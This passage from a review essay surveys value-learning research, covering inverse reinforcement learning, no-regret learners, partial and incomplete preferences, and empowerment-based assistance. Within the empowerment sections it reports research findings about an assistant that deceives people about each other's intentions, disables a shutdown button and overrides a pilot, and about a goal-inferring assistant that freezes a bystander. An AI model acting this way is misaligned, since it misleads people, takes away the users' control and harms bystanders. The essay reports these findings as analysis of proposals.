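The researchers trained these machines with a simulated human whose learning rule they had written themselves, so the work still relied on assumption 4. A machine trained on the wrong learning rule often did harm too. In a later retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still holds that it matters whether a machine models the human's learning, but worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting. Chan also thinks that applying the work to real human data would have made the paper stronger.

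### A learner whose average regret vanishes

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, do without the learning rule. In their main model, the person has a fixed reward function, doesn't know it at first, and sees a reward after each choice. The person may learn in any way at all, as long as their total regret over T choices satisfies

max over a of Σ R(a) − Σ R(aₜ) ≤ f(T), where f(T)/T goes to zero

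The first sum is what the person would have earned by repeating the single choice that was best overall, and the second is what they did earn. If f(T) is the square root of T, the person may fall short by up to 10 points over 100 choices and up to 100 points over 10,000, so the maximum average shortfall per choice drops from 0.1 to 0.01. Researchers call such a person a no-regret learner, although the total regret can keep growing.

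The machine sees the choices but not the rewards. After each choice, it proposes a reward function, and its loss is whatever the person would lose by following that proposal. With rewards between 0 and 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the machine can keep its total loss to at most

1 + f(T)

The machine proposes a reward of 1 for whatever the person chose last time and 0 for everything else. Its first proposal is arbitrary and loses at most 1 point. After that, it repeats the person's choices one step late, so it also repeats their losses. When there are several states, the machine stores the last action in each, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of states.

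This is almost the same as the greedy reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which carried no information about the person's values. Here it identifies a good option, because someone whose average regret vanishes must eventually make mostly good choices. Suppose there are two options and the square-root limit holds. After 10,000 choices, the person has chosen one option at least 5,000 times and lost at most 100 points in total, so that option can be at most 0.02 points worse than the best one.

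The machine can't learn much else. Suppose someone watches only thrillers from the first evening on. If thrillers are worth 1 and documentaries 0, this viewer has no regret, and the same is true if documentaries are worth 0.9. The machine sees identical choices in both cases, so it must give the same estimate of what documentaries are worth. The two values are 0.9 apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.45 in one of the cases, however many evenings the machine observes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of a no-regret learner's rewards.

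How strongly a viewer prefers one film to another matters when the machine faces risk. Suppose it can show the viewer a documentary or toss a coin, with a thriller on heads and no film on tails. If the thriller is worth 1 and seeing no film is worth 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5. The machine should toss the coin if the documentary is worth 0 and show the documentary if it is worth 0.9. The classic way to measure the strength of a preference is through choices between gambles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the formal tools to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. A viewer who only chooses between films doesn't provide that measurement.

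The viewer's early choices might help in practice. Many learning algorithms take longer to tell 1 from 0.9 than to tell 1 from 0, so a viewer who tries many documentaries before giving them up probably doesn't hate them. But the machine can draw this conclusion only if it knows roughly how the viewer learns, so it still needs part of assumption 4.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a learner who never stops making mistakes. This learner always chooses by the Boltzmann formula, applied to an estimate of the rewards that becomes accurate over time. Suppose β = 1, and the viewer can also skip the film. If documentaries are worth 0.9, the viewer eventually picks a thriller on 44% of evenings, a documentary on 40% and no film on 16%. If documentaries are worth 0, the figures are 58%, 21% and 21%. The machine can use the formula to work out the differences in reward from these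 frequencies, and its average error goes to zero as the number of evenings grows.

The result holds only if the machine has the value of β and the viewer keeps choosing inferior options. With β = 10 and a difference of one point between two options, the viewer picks the worse one about once in 22,000 evenings, so the guarantee is almost useless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that Boltzmann choice is a poor model of limited thinking, because a Boltzmann-rational person would need exact estimates of every reward. They conjecture a bound on how closely a machine can match this learner's choice probabilities, but haven't proved it.

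The no-regret model drops assumption 2 and most of assumption 4, but it still requires assumption 3 in the long run. The driver who underestimates the coast road's travel time by six minutes every evening keeps losing a point per trip, and so is not a no-regret learner. Neither is someone who keeps smoking and regretting it. In settings with several states, regret is measured against the best policy from the start, so even one irreversible mistake can disqualify a person who learned everything they could from it.

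### Bounds on how badly people do

Economists had already used the assumption of low regret to infer what bidders want. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) considers advertisers who bid repeatedly in online auctions and assumes only that they learn well enough to keep their regret low. The method keeps every combination of value and regret that fits the bids, instead of estimating a single value.

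Suppose a high bid wins an advertiser 100 clicks a day for $60, and a low bid wins 40 clicks for $12. The advertiser always bids high. The extra 60 clicks cost $48, so if the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth at least 80 cents. If the advertiser may be losing up to $6 a day, a click could be worth as little as 70 cents. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out, allowing more regret makes more values consistent with the bids. When an analyst needs one number, the paper suggests taking the value that implies the least regret. That choice treats the bidder as being as competent as the data permit, so it restores part of the rationality assumption.

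People may not even minimise regret. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) describes an experiment with human players in which Nisan and Noti relaxed the assumption that they do. Their estimates were significantly better than those of the least-regret method.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply a similar idea to several people who pursue the same reward with different weaknesses. Someone specifies an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of optimal, and the algorithm keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. The limits act as linear constraints like Ng and Russell's, but with some slack in each. Adding another person can shrink the set of reward functions but never enlarge it.

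Suppose Ana and Ben drive across town in two stages. Each stage has a main road and a back street that is 5 points better. Ana knows only the first back street and Ben only the second, so each loses 5 points per trip. Maximum-entropy IRL pools their trips, half of which use each back street, and infers that the back streets are no better than the main roads. An algorithm that assumes both drivers always choose the better road infers the same thing, because Ana and Ben choose differently at both stages.

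With a declared limit of 5 points for each driver, both the true reward and its opposite fit, where the opposite makes each back street 5 points worse than the main road. To choose between the remaining candidates, Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a baseline known or assumed to be much worse, and pick the reward under which the demonstrators beat it by the most. If the baseline driver never leaves the main roads, the selected reward makes each back street 5 points better. The best route then uses both back streets, although neither Ana nor Ben has ever driven it.

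Kim and colleagues prove that, under either of two conditions, the set contains only rewards that make the best policy optimal or nearly optimal. The first condition is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy. The second is that every seriously wrong reward would break at least one demonstrator's limit, which is possible even if no demonstrator is good. The second condition also requires the limits to be close to exact.

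They tested the method on 20-by-20 grids with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew just one. Under the learned reward, the truly best policy fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. In another test, a small language model learned a reward from five simulated demonstrators, each able to use one of five arithmetic tools. When all five contributed, the learned reward ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

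Unlike the no-regret model, this model allows mistakes that never go away. It replaces assumptions 3 and 4 with one number per person, which somebody has to supply. Kim and colleagues treat unknown limits as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them while checking the results. That is reasonable for arithmetic, where anyone can check an answer, but for human values, stating how far a person falls short of their own standards already requires some idea of what those standards are. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the limits and the choice of baseline are normative assumptions.

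### Comparisons inside a person's own mental model

All of these methods assume that a complete reward function exists, even if the person has yet to discover it. Armstrong rejects this assumption. In his view, people don't know their reward function because they don't have one until somebody constructs it. They have partial preferences instead, which are small comparisons within their own mental models. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as "this painting is better than that one" and "I don't like getting punched".

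The difference affects how a machine should treat a direct answer. Armstrong imagines a machine that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when asked again. If people know their reward functions, the machine should start making money. If "money" only summarizes how the person pictures life at that moment, the machine should ask about cases the person hasn't pictured, such as being rich with nothing to buy and no friends.

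Armstrong's *Toy model piece #4* defines a partial preference formally. Let W be the set of all possible worlds, each with its whole history. A partial preference consists of a subset X of W and a pairing of each world x in X with a different world l(x), where no two worlds in X share a partner. The person prefers each x to its l(x). For "I'd rather be rich than poor", X contains worlds in which the person is rich, and each one's partner is the same world with the person poor. These pairs don't compare a rich, lonely life with a poor, sociable one.

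An earlier definition of partial preferences allowed almost any pattern of comparisons but needed a complicated procedure to turn them into a utility function. The newer definition is simpler but less flexible. A reader of *Toy model piece #4* asked how it would express "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches", since each apple world can be paired with only one other world. It would take two separate partial preferences, even though the person may have had a single thought.

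To collect partial preferences, a machine would ask about brief imaginary situations, which Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals. The questions have to be short because a long conversation could create preferences that weren't there before. Even a short question can set off a chain of reasoning. Armstrong gives the example of asking whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame cathedral to save a relic if there is a 10% chance that all of them will die. The answer mixes several preferences, so the machine would have to separate them.

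The machine then combines the comparisons into one utility function. It first uses preferences about preferences to adjust the weights of the others. Suppose the diner from the previous section gives the taste of cake a weight of 2 and the health benefits of salad a weight of 1.5. These weights favour cake. But if the diner also wishes they cared less about taste, and the machine halves that weight, salad wins by 1.5 to 1. The diner's behaviour doesn't determine whether the wish should halve the weight or reduce it by a tenth. Armstrong worked through a simple agent of this kind in *Full toy model for preference learning* and thought there might be a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

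The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the proposal as a kind of IRL in which people supply the assumptions and the AI does most of the inference. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic but argues that too many parts of the proposal are designed by hand. Image recognition improved when researchers stopped designing features and used bigger models and more computing power, and value learning might improve in the same way.

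The essay's more specific objection is that most of the difficulty is hidden in the step of extracting partial preferences. To extract them, a machine must describe people at the same level as they describe themselves. Someone who wants to be healthy, for example, is using a concept well above the level of cells and organs. Today, "healthy" and a detailed description of well-functioning organs apply to much the same lives. With better technology they may not, because a person who wants to be healthy might accept artificial organs, while a machine that had learned the detailed description would reject them. There is no particular reason to expect a machine trained only to predict people to use their concepts.

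One commenter replied that people manage to learn the values of foreigners, whose brains encode the world differently, and expected better machine learning to solve the problem, with the machine asking about cases where its candidate interpretations conflict. The essayist answered that the data alone don't determine the right way to generalise, and doubted that people could reliably answer questions about what an AI should do with the far future. Asking more questions would help with artificial organs, which most people can imagine, but it is less clear that it would help with choices nobody has thought about.

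Armstrong's proposal drops assumption 2, and it also drops assumption 3 because it doesn't need people to act well. It starts without assumption 1 but brings it back at the end, because its output is a complete utility function. Armstrong wants a complete function partly because he expects such functions to remain stable in agents that can modify themselves. He also accepts that the function is constructed and depends on some arbitrary choices, so there is no hidden true function to check the result against.

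### Preferences with gaps

A machine could instead leave a person's preferences incomplete, meaning that for some pair of options, the person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Philosophers use small improvements to tell incompleteness from indifference. Suppose someone can't choose between an hour with the children and an hour by the water. If they were indifferent, adding five minutes by the water should make them prefer the water. If they still can't choose, they weren't indifferent between the original options. This test assumes that someone who prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z must prefer x to z. Some philosophers think such cases show only vagueness, while Ruth Chang argues that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

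One way to represent incomplete preferences is with several reward functions at once. The person prefers one option to another only if every function agrees. Suppose one function gives a point for each minute with the children and half a point for each minute by the water, and another does the reverse:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes with the children | 60 | 30 |
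| 60 minutes by the water | 30 | 60 |
| 65 minutes by the water | 32.5 | 65 |

Both functions rank 65 minutes by the water above 60, but they disagree about whether either is better than an hour with the children.

All the functions in this set together describe the person, so no amount of data should reduce them to one. In the case of Ana and Ben, only one candidate reward was true, and more data could eliminate the others. A machine that treats incomplete preferences as uncertainty will keep asking questions until the person gives an answer, and then treat that answer as a preference the person already had.

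Behaviour gives only weak evidence of the difference. If the person picks the water half the time, a Boltzmann model assigns the two options equal value and predicts that five more minutes will change how often they choose it. If the extra time has no such effect, the model is wrong. But people who are still learning also vary their choices, so random-looking behaviour doesn't prove that a preference is missing.

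Dropping completeness is compatible with keeping the rest of the rational model, since a person can act perfectly well on the comparisons they do have. What the machine loses is a recommendation in every case. When the functions disagree, it might simply leave both options open, which is close to the idea of protecting a person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens next. (Incomplete preferences also matter for whether a machine will let people switch it off.)

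### Goals and beliefs for any system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, whether or not it really has them. He called this the intentional stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) expresses the idea mathematically. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the observer knows what the system would do in every situation. The observer imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success, which the system may not be able to see. The system's goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible.

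The imagined environment represents what the system believes, so it can differ from the real one. If the system's behaviour is optimal for some goal in that environment, the observer may attribute that goal and those beliefs to the system. Because McGregor and colleagues vary the environment as well as the goal, even more explanations fit the behaviour than in IRL.

Every system has at least one interpretation under which its behaviour is optimal. An observer can always suppose that the system believes success is impossible whatever it does, which makes all behaviour equally good. If the system never acts at random, the observer can also suppose it believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible, which makes that behaviour the only optimal one. For example, an observer could interpret a thermostat that turns on the heating at 19 degrees as wanting a warm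 room, or as believing that it can't succeed if it ever fails to click at 19 degrees. These interpretations based on beliefs about success closely resemble the indifferent and greedy pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

A system that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal in this sense, because whenever a mixture of two policies is optimal, each policy is also optimal alone. So if a driver takes the motorway on 73% of evenings, no combination of goal and beliefs makes that the only optimal behaviour, unless the model also limits what the driver can do.

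The framework also shows how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose you want at least one message to reach a friend, who has a 90% chance of being at the office and is otherwise at home. You send an email that she will see only at the office. You can then leave one note, at the office or at her home. Her home is the better place, because a note at the office would reach her only if the email did too. An observer who assumed that people leave notes where they expect to find their friends would conclude that you think she is at home. McGregor and colleagues prove that an ideal agent of this kind can always act as though its earlier attempts had failed, even when they probably succeeded.

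One starting point for modelling weaker agents is to ask what is optimal for a system with limited memory. An example is the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory. In a simple version, a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning and never turning both fail. If the driver turns with probability p at each junction, they succeed with probability p(1 − p), which is highest, at one quarter, when p is one half. An observer who assumed the driver had a perfect memory would treat this randomness as error, even though it is the best the driver can do with a bad memory.

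This framework still assumes rationality, since every interpretation treats the system as optimal, sometimes within limits. But when the observer can attribute any goal and any beliefs to the system, assuming optimality rules out no behaviour, so it gives no information about what the system wants. Dennett thought the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say which interpretations are more natural. They suspect the answer lies in limits on what a system can compute.

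## Helping people without inferring their values

The methods in the previous section all infer something about what a person wants. A machine could instead try to expand what the person can do. For example, a robot could unlock every door in a building without knowing which room somebody wants to visit.

### Measuring what a person can do

The standard measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about later states of the world. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as a channel capacity, the engineering term for the most information a communication line can carry. The actions A are the message sent, and the later state S′, or whatever part of it the agent can sense, is the message received:

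empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy in bits. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before seeing the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions.

Suppose a corridor has eight rooms, four of them locked, and a person can walk into any open one. If the person is equally likely to enter each open room, an observer needs two yes-or-no questions to find out which one, so H(S′) is 2 bits. Seeing which door the person chooses removes all the uncertainty, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. Unlocking the other four rooms raises it to log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

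The room the person ends up in must also depend on their choice. If a robot carried them to one of the eight rooms at random whatever they did, knowing their action wouldn't help predict the room, so their empowerment would be 3 − 3 = 0 bits.

The formula doesn't refer to goals or mistakes. The person would reach 3 bits only by picking rooms at random, which few people do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes this imaginary random chooser as a device for scoring a situation, not a model of what the human will do.

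### Estimating empowerment from behaviour

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were the first to use the idea to assist real people. Their software simulated random actions and measured how much the final states varied, but this method becomes impractical when there are many possible futures. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach workable in larger environments by measuring *effective empowerment*. This is the information that a person's actions carry given how the person and the machine actually behave, so measuring it doesn't require searching for the maximum.

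Their method trains a neural network to recognise which later state followed a given moment, with later states from other moments as decoys. One version of the network sees the person's action and another doesn't. The difference between their scores estimates

log [P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state)]

In the corridor with eight open rooms, the probability that the person will end up in the kitchen is 1/8 before they choose a door and 1 after they choose the kitchen door. The second probability is 8 times the first, and the base-2 logarithm of 8 gives 3 bits. The average of this logarithm over many moments is the effective empowerment, which the machine learns by trial and error to increase, both now and later.

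Someone who always goes to the kitchen has an effective empowerment of zero, however many doors are open, because an observer learns nothing new from their choice. This stops the machine from wasting effort on rooms the person never visits. But it also means that someone who loves the kitchen gets the same score as someone who has never thought of going anywhere else.

Myers and colleagues prove that empowerment is linked to reward under certain assumptions. The person must be Boltzmann-rational, it must be possible to reach every state eventually, and the rewards the person might have must be spread evenly over all the states. If the machine also looks far enough ahead, then

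average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

Here e is about 2.72, and the average is over all the rewards the person might have. The corridor shows why the even spread matters. If the person is equally likely to want any of the eight rooms, unlocking the last four raises their chance of reaching the one they want from one half to one. If everyone wants the kitchen and it was already open, unlocking the last four doesn't help. The theorem also gives only a lower bound on the average reward, so a machine could raise empowerment without raising that average. Although the method needs no model of the person, the guarantee relies on both Boltzmann rationality and an assumption about what people might want.

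In one set of experiments, a simulated person walked to a goal on a grid while the assistant moved blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as *AvE*. With five, seven or ten, it earned much more reward, and *AvE* did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues then used the cooking game Overcooked, with a partner program that had learned to play by imitating people:

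| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | *AvE* | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in an empty pot before adding another, even though a second pot was nearly full. But no real people took part, and the reward-inference method was a weak competitor, since random actions easily beat it in the cramped kitchen.

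### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. These models often write a long block with one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

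The method needs no ratings or rewards, only text that people have already written. It cuts each program at a random point and asks a language model how predictable the rest is. It then selects the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

and trains the assistant to write exactly that much and stop. With η = 4, the continuation's probability must be above 1/16, or 0.0625. Suppose the next four words of a program have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The first three together have a probability of 0.36, but the fourth lowers it to 0.036, so the assistant learns to write three words.

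This is linked to empowerment because a word can't carry more information about the rest of the program than its own entropy. Predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence, so they lose little by letting the assistant write it. But unpredictable text doesn't always give them much influence, since a variable's name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

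Although the method can learn from human writing alone, the programs used for training in these experiments were written by another language model, Gemma 3. It made one attempt at each of 4,138 competitive programming problems, and the researchers kept the failed attempts. In tests where Gemma 3 also played the programmer, its success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with assistants trained without the stopping rule.

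Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the new assistant, and the other was the same underlying model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for actual use | 78% | 22% |
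| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), as was the 31% higher acceptance rate. Participants rated the new assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but with 18 people that could easily be chance. The ICML 2026 summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* suggests that people like an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves them the interesting work.

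A simpler explanation is that people like fewer and shorter interruptions. Participants still rejected more than 90% of suggestions. Judging by the averages, they accepted about 17 from the new assistant and 21 from the other. These results measure what people liked and don't show whether they wrote better programs.

### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a more ambitious objective for general-purpose AI, which is to increase the power of all the people it affects over the long term. They argue that people's goals change and that behaviour doesn't determine them, so the machine should never guess what anyone currently wants. It considers every goal a person might have and estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they had it. The person's power is

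W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

The sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can reliably reach any of eight rooms has a power of 3 bits, the same as their empowerment. If they reach the room they want only half the time, the sum is 8 × ¼ = 2 and their power is 1 bit. Because the probabilities are squared, two reliable options give more power than four that work half the time.

V(g) depends on a model of how people pursue goals. In this model, a person sometimes follows habit and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with a β that can vary by situation. The machine therefore has a reason to put people in situations where they think more clearly. The model accounts for social norms through people's habits and their expectations of each other. If people expect others to pass them on a particular side of the street, a robot that passes on the other side gets in their way and makes their goals harder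 to reach.

The model also assumes that people expect the machine to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to give the machine a reason to make binding promises, rather than for its realism. The machine benefits from promising what each of its buttons will do, for example, because people can then plan around the promise.

The simplest version of the formula combines people's power by giving each person with X dependable options a score of −1/X and adding up the scores. Two people with two options each have a total of −1. If one of them drops to a single option, that person's score alone is −1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. The machine then adds up these totals over time in a way that rates steady power above peaks and troughs. It is more likely to choose higher-scoring actions but doesn't always choose the highest, in case the measure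 misses something important.

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because there was only one person, the experiment couldn't test how the machine divides power between people. Their analysis of simple cases suggests that the machine might deceive people about each other's intentions if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It also suggests that the machine would usually let people pause it, but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then lose its help for good.

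### Which outcomes count, and whose

Somebody has to decide which later states count as different. Suppose the person in the corridor could also have a dial with 16 settings that control nothing. If the dial's position is part of the state, the dial provides 4 bits, while unlocking the last four rooms adds only one, so a machine choosing between them would provide the dial. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the state that an agent seeks to control, which could exclude the dial. But the designer has to judge that rooms matter and dial settings don't, which is a normative assumption.

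Effective empowerment bases this judgement partly on the person's behaviour, since a dial that nobody touches adds nothing to the measure. But a person who fidgets with the dial would seem highly empowered. Heitzig and Potham instead need a list of possible goals, all counted equally. They suggest deriving it from what language models have learned about people's goals in general. This avoids studying any particular person, but it still relies on evidence about what people value.

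Helping one person can also reduce another's power. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids. They trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

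| What the assistant can do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For the two weaker assistants, the difference between the objectives could be due to chance, but for the stronger ones it was large. The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander, perhaps because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. So an assistant that infers goals can be worse for bystanders than one that ignores goals. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander usually did at least as well, but the user earned less reward. They note that there is no ground truth about how much weight each person should get.

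Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, accept that such choices are unavoidable. They derive their formulas from explicit axioms and call the remaining settings "normative parameters". One of them, ξ, controls how strongly the machine protects the least powerful. Suppose everyone starts with two options. At ξ = 1, which gives the −1/X scores above, one other person's gain can never justify reducing someone to a single option, but two people's gains can, for example if each of them ends up with five options. At ξ = 3, at least eight others would have to gain. Data about what people do could not determine which setting is right.

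Another difficulty is that people often want to use up their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and then has far fewer choices of holiday. A machine that only protected options would discourage them from having the child. Du and colleagues saw a simple version of this problem in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues also used. With too much weight on empowerment, the software overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because landing ends the pilot's ability to go anywhere else.

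The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* defends the approach on the grounds that power is useful for nearly all final goals. Its author replied to critics that a pilot with limited fuel and a life to return to would gain more power by landing than by hovering. This is plausible for long-term decisions, but people also give up some power for immediate pleasure, as when they spend money on a good meal. For such short-term choices, the author suggests using learned human values, which requires inferring what people want.

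### Whether more options help people who choose badly

A machine that maximises empowerment in its original sense would offer as many options as possible, even to someone who struggles to choose. Heitzig and Potham's measure takes that struggle into account. Suppose each option on a menu fulfils a different goal, achieving the goal is worth 1 point, and the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2:

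| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

Power is highest at about e^β − 1 options, which here is six. For a more careful person with β = 3, the peak would be at 19. The same reasoning can lead the machine to check an instruction before carrying it out. If people give the wrong command 10% of the time and a short delay reduces the benefit by 1%, the best policy is to ask for confirmation once.

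These examples involve random mistakes, but habitual mistakes are harder to handle. Ellis and colleagues suggest that assistants outside coding could automatically take whatever action a user would predictably take. For someone who smokes every day and wants to quit, that might mean ordering more cigarettes. The power measure includes habits, so the machine could take into account that cigarettes in the house make it harder for this person to stop. But having them there also makes it easier to smoke, and the measure counts both goals equally. The machine's only reason to favour stopping would be that illness reduces a person's power later, so it would give the same advice to a contented smoker who had weighed the risks.

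Heitzig and Potham's approach drops the reward function, but their machine still needs a planner, meaning a model of how people would act if they had a given goal. Observed behaviour can't supply this model by itself. If the machine overestimates how well people choose, it will also overestimate their power and offer them too much. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking" and call for independent critics to test the whole approach.

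The best defence of Heitzig and Potham's approach is that it needs far less information about each individual than IRL does. Designers openly choose a list of goals and a few parameters, and the machine never has to infer what a particular person wants. Heitzig and Potham also describe a compromise, in which the machine starts by treating all goals equally and gradually gives more weight to those the person seems to have. The faster it learns, the closer it comes to playing an assistance game, and the more it depends on interpreting the person's behaviour correctly.

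## The objection that values are not a reward function

Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing what people want because behaviour doesn't settle the question. Other critics of IRL think a reward function is the wrong kind of object to represent human values, so even a machine with a perfect model of human error would learn the wrong thing. They reject assumption 1 from the first section, that a person has one fixed and complete reward function.

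Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the fullest case for this objection. They oppose what they call the "preferentist" view, which holds that preferences adequately represent values, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that an aligned machine satisfies people's preferences. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample leans towards such work because they found the papers by following citations to four well-known papers on learning from human preferences.

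### Preferences leave out reasons

A preference only ranks one option above another. Suppose a law student turns down a job at a large firm. She might object to one of its clients, dislike the long hours or be doing what her parents want. If the firm drops the client, she should reconsider in the first case but not in the others. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so a machine can't predict from it what she would do next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a machine must learn why people prefer things before it can extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse.

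IRL researchers can reply that a reward function may include reasons of a kind. Abbeel and Ng's reward is a weighted sum of features, so it could have one feature for the firm's clients and another for its hours. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a first step, but they argue that many values are not simple features. For example, to judge whether an action was helpful, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. A weighted sum also assumes that people can trade every value against every other.

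Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each relevant value. The person then weighs the values against each other where possible, in a way that depends on the context, and may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person decides using this possibly incomplete ranking. An ordinary reward function represents only the result of the second stage. They doubt that decisions alone contain enough information to reconstruct the evaluations in the first stage, and suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for words such as "helpful".

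### Two careers on one scale

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a standard example of values that can't be measured on a common scale. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. Slightly higher pay for the lawyer wouldn't make law seem better, so by the small-improvement test described earlier, the careers aren't equally good either.

Suppose the law student faces this choice. She rates each career out of ten for security and artistic fulfilment, and a machine combines the ratings using a weight w:

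U = (1 − w) × security + w × fulfilment

| Career | Security | Fulfilment | U at w = 0.4 | U at w = 0.5 | U at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Law with higher pay | 8.1 | 2 | 5.66 | 5.05 | 4.44 |
| Music | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 5 | 5.6 |

At w = 0.5, the careers tie, so the pay rise makes the career that gets it better. At any other weight, one career is better even before the rise. No weight, and no other formula that gives each career a single number, can reproduce her judgement that neither career is better, with or without the rise.

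Someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different occasions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a machine will misread this as irrationality if it assumes a reward function can represent her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a machine might steer people towards one of two careers before they have formed any preference between them.

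Some philosophers explain such cases by vagueness, while Ruth Chang says that the options are "on a par" and argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that such options can still be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a simpler explanation, that one career is better but the student doesn't know enough to see it.

Ruth Chang's "chaining argument" starts from the premise that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. If one small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo.

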